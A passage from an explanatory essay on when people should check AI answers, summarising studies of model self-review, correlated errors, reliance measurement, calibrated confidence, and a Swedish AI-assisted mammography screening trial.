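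Asking the same model again takes seconds, but the model is likely to repeat its mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed answers to graduate-level science questions that students had put to models 50 times each. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on most questions. Those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time, barely below the 52% error rate across all questions. Consistency was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned step by step, with an error rate of 28% for consistent answers and 42% overall.

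Asking a model to judge its own answer has the same weakness. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open-weight models on questions about medical images. When asked to check their own wrong answers in a new session, the models accepted 71% of them. When they answered the question again without seeing their earlier answer, they repeated essentially the same error 79% of the time. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than another model's.

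Larger models also miss many errors in their own work. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them in new sessions. It caught about 27% of the errors overall, including 48% of factual errors but only 13% of failures to allow for context. If 5% of answers are wrong and a check catches 27% of the errors, an answer that passes still has a 3.7% chance of being wrong. The check may be worth a few seconds, but passing it should raise confidence in an answer only slightly.

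Different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

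Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much a second model can catch. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts as true, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. The second model exposes a mistake by the first whenever it rejects the claim.

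| Correlation between errors | False claims both accept | First model's mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The two middle values are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured on 15 open-weight models, using verdicts read from the models' internal activity. The correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. Choosing a second model from another family helps, but only if it is about as accurate as the first. If it accepts 20% of false claims, it exposes only 49% of the first model's mistakes, fewer than a same-family model as accurate as the first would. In the study, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, but another way of reading the verdicts reversed the order.

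Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reached a similar conclusion with the same 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of them, while one by Claude and one by another developer's model caught 56.7%. But that was not significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 caught, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude did when reviewing its own work.

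The choice of AI checker matters far more than these averages suggest. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that the best system caught about 70% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers, while two open-weight systems each caught under 3%.

How many errors a check catches also depends on the checker's instructions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), AI checkers caught 31% of omissions in faulty reasoning when given general instructions and 79% when given a list of the kinds of error to look for. The false-alarm rate was 20% in both cases. Instructions aimed specifically at omissions raised the catch rate to 90% but the false-alarm rate to 50%. If 50 of 1,000 answers had an omission, checkers given these instructions instead of the list would catch about five more omissions and raise 285 more false alarms.

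### Checking only the claim that matters

Fully checking a long answer takes a lot of time. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) collected 3,481 AI Overviews on medical questions, which averaged 283 words. Those with citations averaged 8.5 sources. At a minute per source, opening all of them would take eight to nine minutes. Few questions justify that much time, but a decision seldom depends on every sentence in the answer.

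Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot about a trip and gets nine claims, eight about buses and restaurants and one about whether she needs a visa. Each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a one-minute check catches 80% of errors. A mistake about a bus or restaurant would lose her five minutes, and one about the visa would lose her five hours.

| | Time spent | Average loss prevented | Net saving |
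|---|---|---|---|
| Check all nine claims | 9 min | 5.4 min | −3.6 min |
| Check only the visa | 1 min | 4.8 min | 3.8 min |

She should check the visa claim and leave the rest unchecked. The break-even error rate is about 0.4% for the visa claim and 25% for each of the others. If she treated the answer as a single item to check or accept, she would accept all of it, including the one claim worth a minute to check.

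A narrow check can also work better for an AI checker. Jin and colleagues had their models turn each doubtful answer into a small question about what the image showed, then answer that question without seeing the original answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had previously accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones.

It can be hard to tell which claim matters. The traveller knows that a visa problem can stop her at the airport. Wu, the sesame farmer, needed to check that none of the four products in his spraying plan would harm sesame, but a spraying plan may never state that assumption. A reader can look for such assumptions by asking what, if false, would make the decision turn out badly. That would have led Wu to one short question for the advice line.

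### Better checks or no check

Over time, people should improve checks this weak rather than skip them, and developers can make checking easier for millions of readers at once. In interviews with Warren and colleagues, users said that they might not click on sources when in a rush and preferred to see the relevant passage quoted beside the claim. Fok and Weld similarly suggest that even a drawing of 90% of the route through the maze might save enough work to be useful, although the person would have to find the rest herself.

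Readers can also share a check. If a tutor spends 30 minutes verifying AI-written notes for 200 students, that works out to nine seconds per student. *Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course that labelled its AI study materials as verified by an expert, and found that students trusted the label because they knew the person behind it. It warns that such a label can stay in place after the checking has become cursory, and recommends recording who checked what and when.

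A reader has to decide using the checks available now, however good future ones may be. If 5% of formulas are wrong, an analyst who rereads one for a monthly report spends more time than she saves. Rereading can also make her feel that she has checked the formula when she has barely done so.

Skipping a poor check doesn't mean that the analyst should accept the answer. Suppose she needs a budget formula from a model that is wrong 17.1% of the time, she would lose 250 minutes to an error, and she has no way to test the formula. If she used it unchecked, she would lose an average of 43 minutes. Rereading it is worthwhile by the break-even rule, but it reduces the total only to about 36 minutes, including the two minutes spent rereading. If she could write a reliable formula herself in 15 minutes, she should do that instead.

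## What readers do when confidence is calibrated

Calibrated confidence gives a reader the chance of error she needs to apply the break-even rule, but she still has to act on it sensibly. To find out whether readers do, researchers need to score their decisions on more than whether each answer turned out to be right.

### Scoring reliance against a rational benchmark

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in how reliance is usually scored. In many experiments, people with AI help do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong AI answers, a sign of overreliance.

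Guo and colleagues provide a way to calculate Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard. They look only at cases where a person's own answer differs from the AI's, and define her reliance level as the share of these cases in which she goes with the AI. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases and answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the more likely one. The person overrelies if her reliance level is higher than the ideal one and underrelies if it is lower.

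Two people can accept an AI's answers equally often and perform very differently, because one may accept the good answers and the other the bad ones. Guo and colleagues therefore divide a person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from accepting too many or too few of the AI's answers overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong ones. They separate the two by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do if forced to accept the same share of AI answers as the person did.

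Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right 80% of the time on 60 of the questions and 30% of the time on the other 40. The analyst has enough information to tell the two kinds apart but uses it poorly. She accepts the AI's answer on 50 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second.

| Policy | AI answers accepted | Right decisions, on average |
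|---|---|---|
| Always keep her own answer | 0 | 40 |
| Always accept the AI's answer | 100 | 60 |
| Accept the AI's answer only where it is the better bet | 60 | 76 |
| Accept 70 AI answers, chosen as well as possible | 70 | 72 |
| What the analyst did | 70 | 62 |

By combining her judgement with the AI's, she could have made 16 more right decisions than by always accepting its answer, but she made only two more. Of the 14 she missed, she lost four by accepting 70 answers instead of 60, and ten by misjudging which ones to accept. She does overrely, but persuading her to trust the AI less in general would recover four right decisions at most.

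Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's team had suspected that the AI's explanations didn't help because people relied on it too much. Participants did accept the AI's answers too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions.

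In a second experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by considering the participants' judgments as well. In a third, participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

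However, the ideal decision-maker may be an unrealistically high standard. When nearly every case in an experiment is unique, the data can't be used to estimate how often the AI is right on cases of that kind. The main calculation then assumes the ideal decision-maker knew each outcome beforehand, which brings back the hindsight that strategy grading was meant to avoid. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper limit, and they reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases. Their method also leaves out checking, since the person can only choose between two answers she already has.

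### Less time on confident answers

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested what people do with calibrated confidence when they can also check. In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. The statements came from a database of about 42,000, written from Wikipedia text and tables, and 65.4% of them were true.

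Each statement appeared with an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for every statement they judged correctly, and giving more accurate probability estimates improved their chance of winning another $20. After judging each statement, they learned whether it was true.

Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o without internet access. They recalibrated the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "true" and "false" against the actual share of true statements. Answering "false" at a score of 0.2 was therefore as reliable as answering "true" at 0.8. The researchers told participants that the scores were calibrated and tested whether they had understood.

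Participants spent an average of 47 seconds per statement and reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. They checked less when the AI was more confident. They took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement as certainly true than when it gave a score of 0.5, and they used the search link and other sources less. The break-even rule also recommends less checking at higher confidence.

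Their accuracy was less impressive. They judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed the AI. The averages are close because participants did better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the score was 0.5, the AI was no better than chance, and participants were right 62% of the time. But when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

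A second experiment had 2,000 new participants. In one part, participants saw only three possible scores, each the average for a range of statements. When they saw 0.81, they were right 78% of the time, so for every 100 such statements they changed about three more right answers to wrong than wrong answers to right.

Under the break-even rule, false alarms did more harm than the review prevented, even without counting the participants' time. Raising the stakes would not make such a review worthwhile unless it also led people to review more carefully, because the errors added by the review would do more harm too.

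### Accepting the confident answers outright

Agarwal and colleagues used the first experiment to estimate how accurate other ways of dividing the work would be, then tested them in the second. The best policy automatically accepted the AI's answer when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and had people judge the remaining statements while seeing the AI's score.

| Who decides | Accuracy expected from the first experiment | Accuracy in the second experiment | People's time per statement |
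|---|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's score | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 s |
| People, with the AI's score | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 s |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its score | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 s |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its score | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 s |

The 73.5% is the accuracy measured in the first experiment, and the other figures in that column are predictions. The times are averages over all statements in the second experiment, counting automatically accepted ones as zero.

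Accepting confident answers without any review raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and cut people's time by 55%, so skipping the check was the better policy for these participants and statements. On the uncertain statements, seeing the AI's score made almost no difference to accuracy.

The cutoffs of 0.33 and 0.69 depend only on accuracy, because Agarwal and colleagues didn't account for effort. Counting it would favour even less checking. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, so people's work on the uncertain statements added 1.6 right answers per 100 statements. That work took about 33 minutes, or 21 minutes for each extra right answer. Unless avoiding an error is worth more than 21 minutes of work, it would be better to accept all the AI's answers.

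For a participant, 1.6 right answers were worth 56 cents in bonuses and a slightly better chance in the lottery. Someone who cared only about time and money could reasonably have followed the AI on every statement.

### Too much faith in their own judgement

Participants' own estimates suggest that they ignored the AI's confident answers because they thought too much of themselves, rather than too little of the AI. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. These errors were especially common among people who hadn't used outside sources.

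Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI's score and to their own evidence. They used judgements made without the score to measure how reliable participants' own evidence was, and compared these with judgements made with the score to measure how far each kind of evidence moved participants' estimates. Participants gave the AI's score nearly the right weight but gave far too much to their own evidence. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the slight underweighting of the AI's score would have raised it by only 0.1.

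The researchers didn't preregister this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines the two kinds of evidence in the same way. By contrast, radiologists in an earlier study by some of the same researchers gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident in their own readings. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it.

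The method of Guo and colleagues applies only roughly to this experiment, because participants gave their estimates after seeing the AI's confidence score. Always following the AI gives 73.3% accuracy. A statistical model that made the best use of the AI's scores and the participants' estimates reached 75.3%. Participants who saw the scores averaged 73.3% over the two experiments, so they gained almost none of the two available points. The rule that automatically accepted confident answers gained 1.6 points.

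If people give a calibrated score too little weight, a developer might be tempted to exaggerate it. People achieved 73.5% accuracy with honest scores. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that exaggerating the scores would raise this to 74.7% if people treated them as they had treated the honest ones. Once people learned what the exaggerated scores meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%.

### How much harm the reduced effort did

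Spending less time on confident answers could still have been a mistake if participants gathered worse evidence of their own as a result. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often that evidence alone would have led to the right answer, and how much this changed when participants could see the AI's score.

| AI's score | Change in time per statement | Change in how often people's own evidence gives the right answer |
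|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | −4.4 s | −2.7 points |
| 0.25 to 0.75 | −1.0 s | +0.2 points |
| Above 0.75 | −7.0 s | −0.3 points |
| All statements | −3.7 s | −0.1 points |

Only the drop for scores below 0.25 is distinguishable from chance, and only barely. The researchers suggest that low scores had more effect because they were rare. Participants cut their time most when the score was above 0.75, and their own evidence was hardly worse. So people in this experiment lost little by checking confident answers less, and lost more by overruling those answers when their evidence didn't justify it.

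The same comparison could have a different result where effort matters more. Agarwal and colleagues cite a field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and recruiters made better decisions with a less precise one. In Agarwal and colleagues' own experiment, showing the scores reduced effort by only about a tenth on average.

### What a stronger model would change

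GPT-4o is now an old model, so Agarwal and colleagues also projected the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with web search. They asked it for the probability that each of 5,000 statements was true and recalibrated those probabilities. The model alone judged 86.4% of the statements correctly. Projected accuracy is 83.0% if people judge every statement while seeing the model's probability, so having people review everything would add more than three errors per 100 statements.

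The best policy would still leave 13.9% of statements to people (compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o), but this would improve on the AI alone by less than half a percentage point. Most of these statements have scores close to the cutoffs, where people are barely more accurate than the AI.

The projection assumes that people would treat a score of 0.7 from GPT-5.6 Sol as they treated a score of 0.7 from GPT-4o. That may not hold if the stronger model's remaining errors are harder to find with a quick search. However, the model is probably more accurate than the measured 86.4%. The researchers inspected 20 of its apparent errors and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that proportion held for all its apparent errors, its true error rate would be about 5%.

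People who use GPT-5.6 Sol directly don't get these recalibrated scores, and its stated confidence in Sánchez's document test was far too high to give them the results projected here.

### From fact-checking to other decisions

The experiment supports the idea that people can do better by accepting calibrated, confident answers than by reviewing them. But the conditions made it unusually easy to rely on the scores. The researchers told participants that the scores were calibrated, and participants saw the truth after every statement. Chatbot users rarely get such assurance or feedback. The statements were also politically neutral, so participants had little reason to want a particular answer to be true.

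The cutoffs in particular should not be carried over to other decisions. A score of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of error. Accepting an answer with that score made sense in the experiment because the alternative, a brief review by an amateur, produced even more errors. Every error also carried the same small penalty. A traveller with a 30% chance of being misinformed about a visa has far more to lose, and she can do a much better check by looking at the consulate's website.

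When participants reviewed a statement, some opened a source and others guessed from what they remembered. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average result of whatever participants chose to do, so they can't say how accurate participants would have been if they had carefully looked up every confident statement.

### Assigning one reader or two to a mammogram

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, tested a similar division of work with professionals, high stakes and an AI that is not a language model. In Europe, two radiologists usually read every screening mammogram, so the second reading checks the first. MASAI used the AI's risk score to decide which mammograms needed a second reading.

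Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this system or to standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an interim safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues. The few examinations that the software failed to score received standard double reading.

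The score is a ranking, not a probability of cancer. The manufacturer set it so that roughly a tenth of examinations would fall at each level, although only 7.2% of those in the AI group scored 10. Someone has to count the cancers at each level to learn what a score means, much as a reader recalibrates a chatbot's confidence by counting its errors. Lång and colleagues counted the cancers at each level for about 40,000 women in the AI group.

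| Risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The score therefore separated the examinations very well by cancer risk. Lång and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women when every examination is read twice. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, the single reader found only 0.2 cancers per 1,000 in total. A second reading of those examinations would have been a poor use of a radiologist's time unless the first reader was missing most of the cancers.

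Two later papers give results for the whole trial. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported the cancers detected and the workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, followed the women for interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one.

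| | With the AI's score | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

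Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings and detected 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false positives. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but chance could explain that difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range rules out an increase of more than 20%, which is what Gommers and colleagues had set out to do.

The extra detections don't show that one reader is better than two, because the software also helped radiologists read the examinations. It marked suspicious areas on those that scored 8 or more, and radiologists could see the risk score while they read. Lång and colleagues intended the score to make them more alert on high-risk examinations and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. The trial tested the whole system together, so it can't separate the effect of this help from the effect of fewer second readings.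 It does show that the help more than made up for any cancers missed by dropping the second reading.

The radiologists often overruled the AI. The researchers told them to call back every woman in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 38.9% of these women. Hernström and colleagues say false positives stayed low because the radiologists were free to overrule the software. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, amateurs who overruled confident answers made the results worse.

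A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports dropping a second check on low-risk cases, but it didn't test having no radiologist check them at all. It involved a single reading centre with mostly experienced radiologists, one make of mammography machine and one AI system. The researchers didn't measure the time saved. At the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours.

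Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of safety could lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much over time. Detection seems to have improved during the 20 months in which the trial enrolled women. The AI group's advantage in detection was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, which Hernström and colleagues think may reflect growing experience with the system and greater trust in it. But a radiologist who finds one cancer in about 5,000 low-risk examinations could work for months without finding any, and the trial was too short to show how carefully she would look after several years.

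## What readers do when confidence misleads

Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment saw calibrated scores. In other experiments, confident answers are often wrong, and people accept many of the wrong ones. Researchers usually call this overreliance, but accepting wrong answers doesn't by itself show that people had a bad policy for relying on the AI. An experiment can show that only if participants could have known how often the AI was wrong and would have done better by checking more or relying on it less.

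### Confident wording

Zhou and colleagues asked 25 participants hard questions about capital cities, such as Palau's. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of a reply from a fictional AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that expressed certainty and about 10% of those that expressed doubt. They also relied on nearly 90% of plain statements such as "The answer is", which is how the models in the study phrased most answers unless asked to express their certainty.

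Three more groups of 25 saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and got feedback after each choice. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look up the answer earned nothing. Half of Marvin's answers were wrong. For one group, Marvin sounded certain only when right and doubtful only when wrong, and participants made the right choice 97% of the time. For another, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, so only 66% of the confident answers in those rounds were right. Participants relied on 81% of those confident answers, including 73% of the wrong ones.

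Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but the scoring rewarded it. Relying on every confident answer would have earned an average of 0.32 points per answer (0.66 − 0.34), while looking them all up would have earned nothing. By these figures, participants earned about 0.31 points per confident answer, almost as much as the best policy based on wording alone.

That policy was good only because of the game's scoring. Outside the game, looking up a capital takes seconds and gives the right answer. If a look-up had earned 0.9 points, a full point minus a tenth for the effort, relying on Marvin would have been a clear mistake.

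This group's later choices are harder to defend. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's confident answers were all correct, but the group made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group that had started with an underconfident Marvin. The first group relied on few hedged answers, so most of its mistakes must have been looking up confident answers that were correct. Participants could not have known that Marvin had improved, but relying on confident answers would have been worthwhile even at their earlier accuracy of 66%. In this game, then, the overconfident AI eventually led people to check too much. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants as probably careless, so people in general may do worse than these figures suggest.

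In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) extended this work beyond English. They had GPT-4o and two Llama models answer 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and express their certainty in words. In a separate task, 45 bilingual participants each for French, German and Japanese saw the opening words of replies to questions about capitals, half in English and half in their other language, and chose whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. The researchers left Mandarin out of this task because the models hardly ever hedged in it.

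| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wording that participants relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's confidently worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| The two rates multiplied ("overreliance risk") | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The last row estimates how often a reader would accept a confidently worded answer that was wrong. The estimate combines a rate from exam questions with one from questions about capitals, so nobody observed this happening. The measure also counts every accepted error as overreliance, so a reader can score zero with a fallible model only by never relying on it. GPT-4o's confidently worded English answers were right 89% of the time, but participants still chose to look up a third of them. For a question of little importance, that may be too much checking. The smaller Llama model's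 confidently worded German answers were wrong 77% of the time, and relying on those would be a serious mistake. But participants never learned which model they were using or whether any answer was right, so they couldn't have adjusted their reliance to match.

GPT-4o hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. That reduces whatever protection the extra hedging gives Japanese readers, and Rathi and colleagues treat it as an added danger. It may also be a sensible reading of the language, because where speakers hedge out of habit, a hedge is weaker evidence of doubt. The models' accuracy supports discounting hedges, since GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded certain, and the Llama models were about equally accurate however they worded their answers.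 A reader who ignored the Llama models' hedges was right to, but should have ignored their expressions of certainty too.

### Long explanations and confidence labels

People also judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the confidence implied by its token probabilities. In their first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

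Readers overestimated the models' accuracy and struggled to tell right answers from wrong ones. The models' own confidence, measured by token probabilities, had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information that readers didn't get from the models' explanations.

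A second experiment, with 179 people, varied how certain the explanations sounded and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version stated only the answer and the model's confidence. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations. But the AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest version, so the extra text didn't help them spot errors.

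The participants' false beliefs did little to reduce their accuracy, because they had no better information to rely on. After seeing the model's answer to each multiple-choice question, they gave their own, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When the two differed, the participants were right 33% of the time and the model 39%, so they would have done slightly better by always following it. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, participants were better at judging the model's accuracy, but their own answers were no more accurate.

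The experiment therefore shows that readers misjudge the chance of error, but not how they would act on that judgement if they could check, because the researchers told participants in the trivia task not to look anything up. The misjudgement could matter a lot when readers can check. Their calibration error for GPT-3.5 was about 0.29. With a gap of that size, someone who mistook a 45% chance of error for 16% would wrongly skip every check with a break-even rate between the two. For example, they would skip a ten-minute check that would reliably catch a 40-minute mistake, which has a break-even rate of 25%.

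In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested explicit confidence labels. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After each attempt, participants saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten puzzles. In an earlier pilot, people working alone got about 26% right.

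The researchers call a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Of the 20 suggestions, eight were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated, and five had medium confidence. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated suggestions and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated ones.

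This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a single answer can't show whether an AI is calibrated. Labelling answers one at a time amounts to judging confidence by whether each answer was right, and the result largely follows from people accepting confident suggestions more often. Every participant also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

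Still, misleading labels in the experiment led people to ignore good advice more often than to follow bad advice. Fregosi and colleagues measured how often people gave up a right answer for a wrong suggestion, using a scale on which 1 means they gave it up as often as they kept it. The result was 0.46 for suggestions with high confidence and 0.14 for those with low confidence, so most people who had solved the puzzle kept their answer even when the wrong suggestion had high confidence. A similar scale covered people who had answered wrongly and then saw a right suggestion, with 1 meaning they stayed wrong as often as they corrected themselves. The result was 5.96 when the AI had low confidence.

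A participant who knew how accurate the AI and its labels were would have paid little attention to the labels, since only eight of the 15 high and low labels were accurate. He would have accepted the AI's answer whenever he thought his own was less than 50% likely to be right. But nobody had told participants how accurate the AI or its labels were, so they could reasonably assume that "high confidence" meant an answer was more likely to be right.

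### Wrong answers to easy puzzles

In all these experiments, participants had no good check or got no credit for using one. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) instead adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose answers people can check in seconds. In each question, the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. The best-known question of this type says that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05.

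Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o while they worked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short, confident explanation. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked without the chatbot and 238 had access to it. Those with access consulted it on just over half the questions, following 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

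People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call accepting an AI's answer uncritically "cognitive surrender".

The wrong answers did less damage than the 79.8% suggests, because they were the ones people tend to reach on their own. People working alone got 54.2% of the questions wrong, and people given wrong chatbot answers got 68.5% wrong. The chatbot therefore caused about 14 extra errors per 100 questions, and the other 54 would probably have occurred anyway.

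Access to the chatbot also raised overall accuracy in most conditions, even though half its answers were wrong. The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some only 30 seconds per question. In the third, with 450 people, some received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right.

| | Right without the chatbot | Right with the chatbot available |
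|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Second: no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second: 30-second limit | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third: payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The 51.3% is the average of the two results for right and wrong chatbot answers. In the second and third experiments, each person answered only one question without the chatbot, so each difference is uncertain by several points. But the pattern suggests that most participants gained a little by using the chatbot as they did. Only those given payment and feedback, who did much better unaided, gained nothing.

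They could have gained far more by using the chatbot and checking its answers. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and catches nine errors in ten, and a participant in the paid group values her time at $12 an hour. Each check costs her 3.3 cents of time and each error costs her 20 cents, ignoring the lottery, so checking is worthwhile if more than about 18.5% of the answers are wrong. With half the answers wrong, she should check every one. But if she assumed the chatbot was wrong only 5% of the time, it made sense to skip the check. Participants who weren't paid for right answers had even less reason to check.

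The effort of checking and the chance of catching an error also vary between people. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test accepted fewer wrong answers in the first experiment. Someone who finds the arithmetic hard needs longer to check it and catches fewer errors, so she has less to gain from checking.

Shaw and Nave infer how people were thinking from whether their answers were right. When participants consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, the researchers counted accepting that answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and replacing it with the right one as "cognitive offloading", or using the AI as a tool while still thinking (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but were still wrong. Surrender, measured this way, includes people who checked the sum but missed the error, and leaves out people who accepted a right answer without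 checking it.

The paper does say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. Nave similarly says in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that if the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender to it". As advice, Nave's point has the same weakness as outcome grading, because a user can't know beforehand whether the AI is right.

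### Higher stakes and longer deliberation

Under the break-even rule, a larger loss from an error justifies more checking. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, tested whether people respond this way, using an image classifier rather than a language model. Participants judged whether imaginary creatures made of blocks had a disease, which they could recognise by finding at least two symptoms. They judged 40 pictures alone, then judged them again in a different order with the AI's suggestions, 12 of which were wrong.

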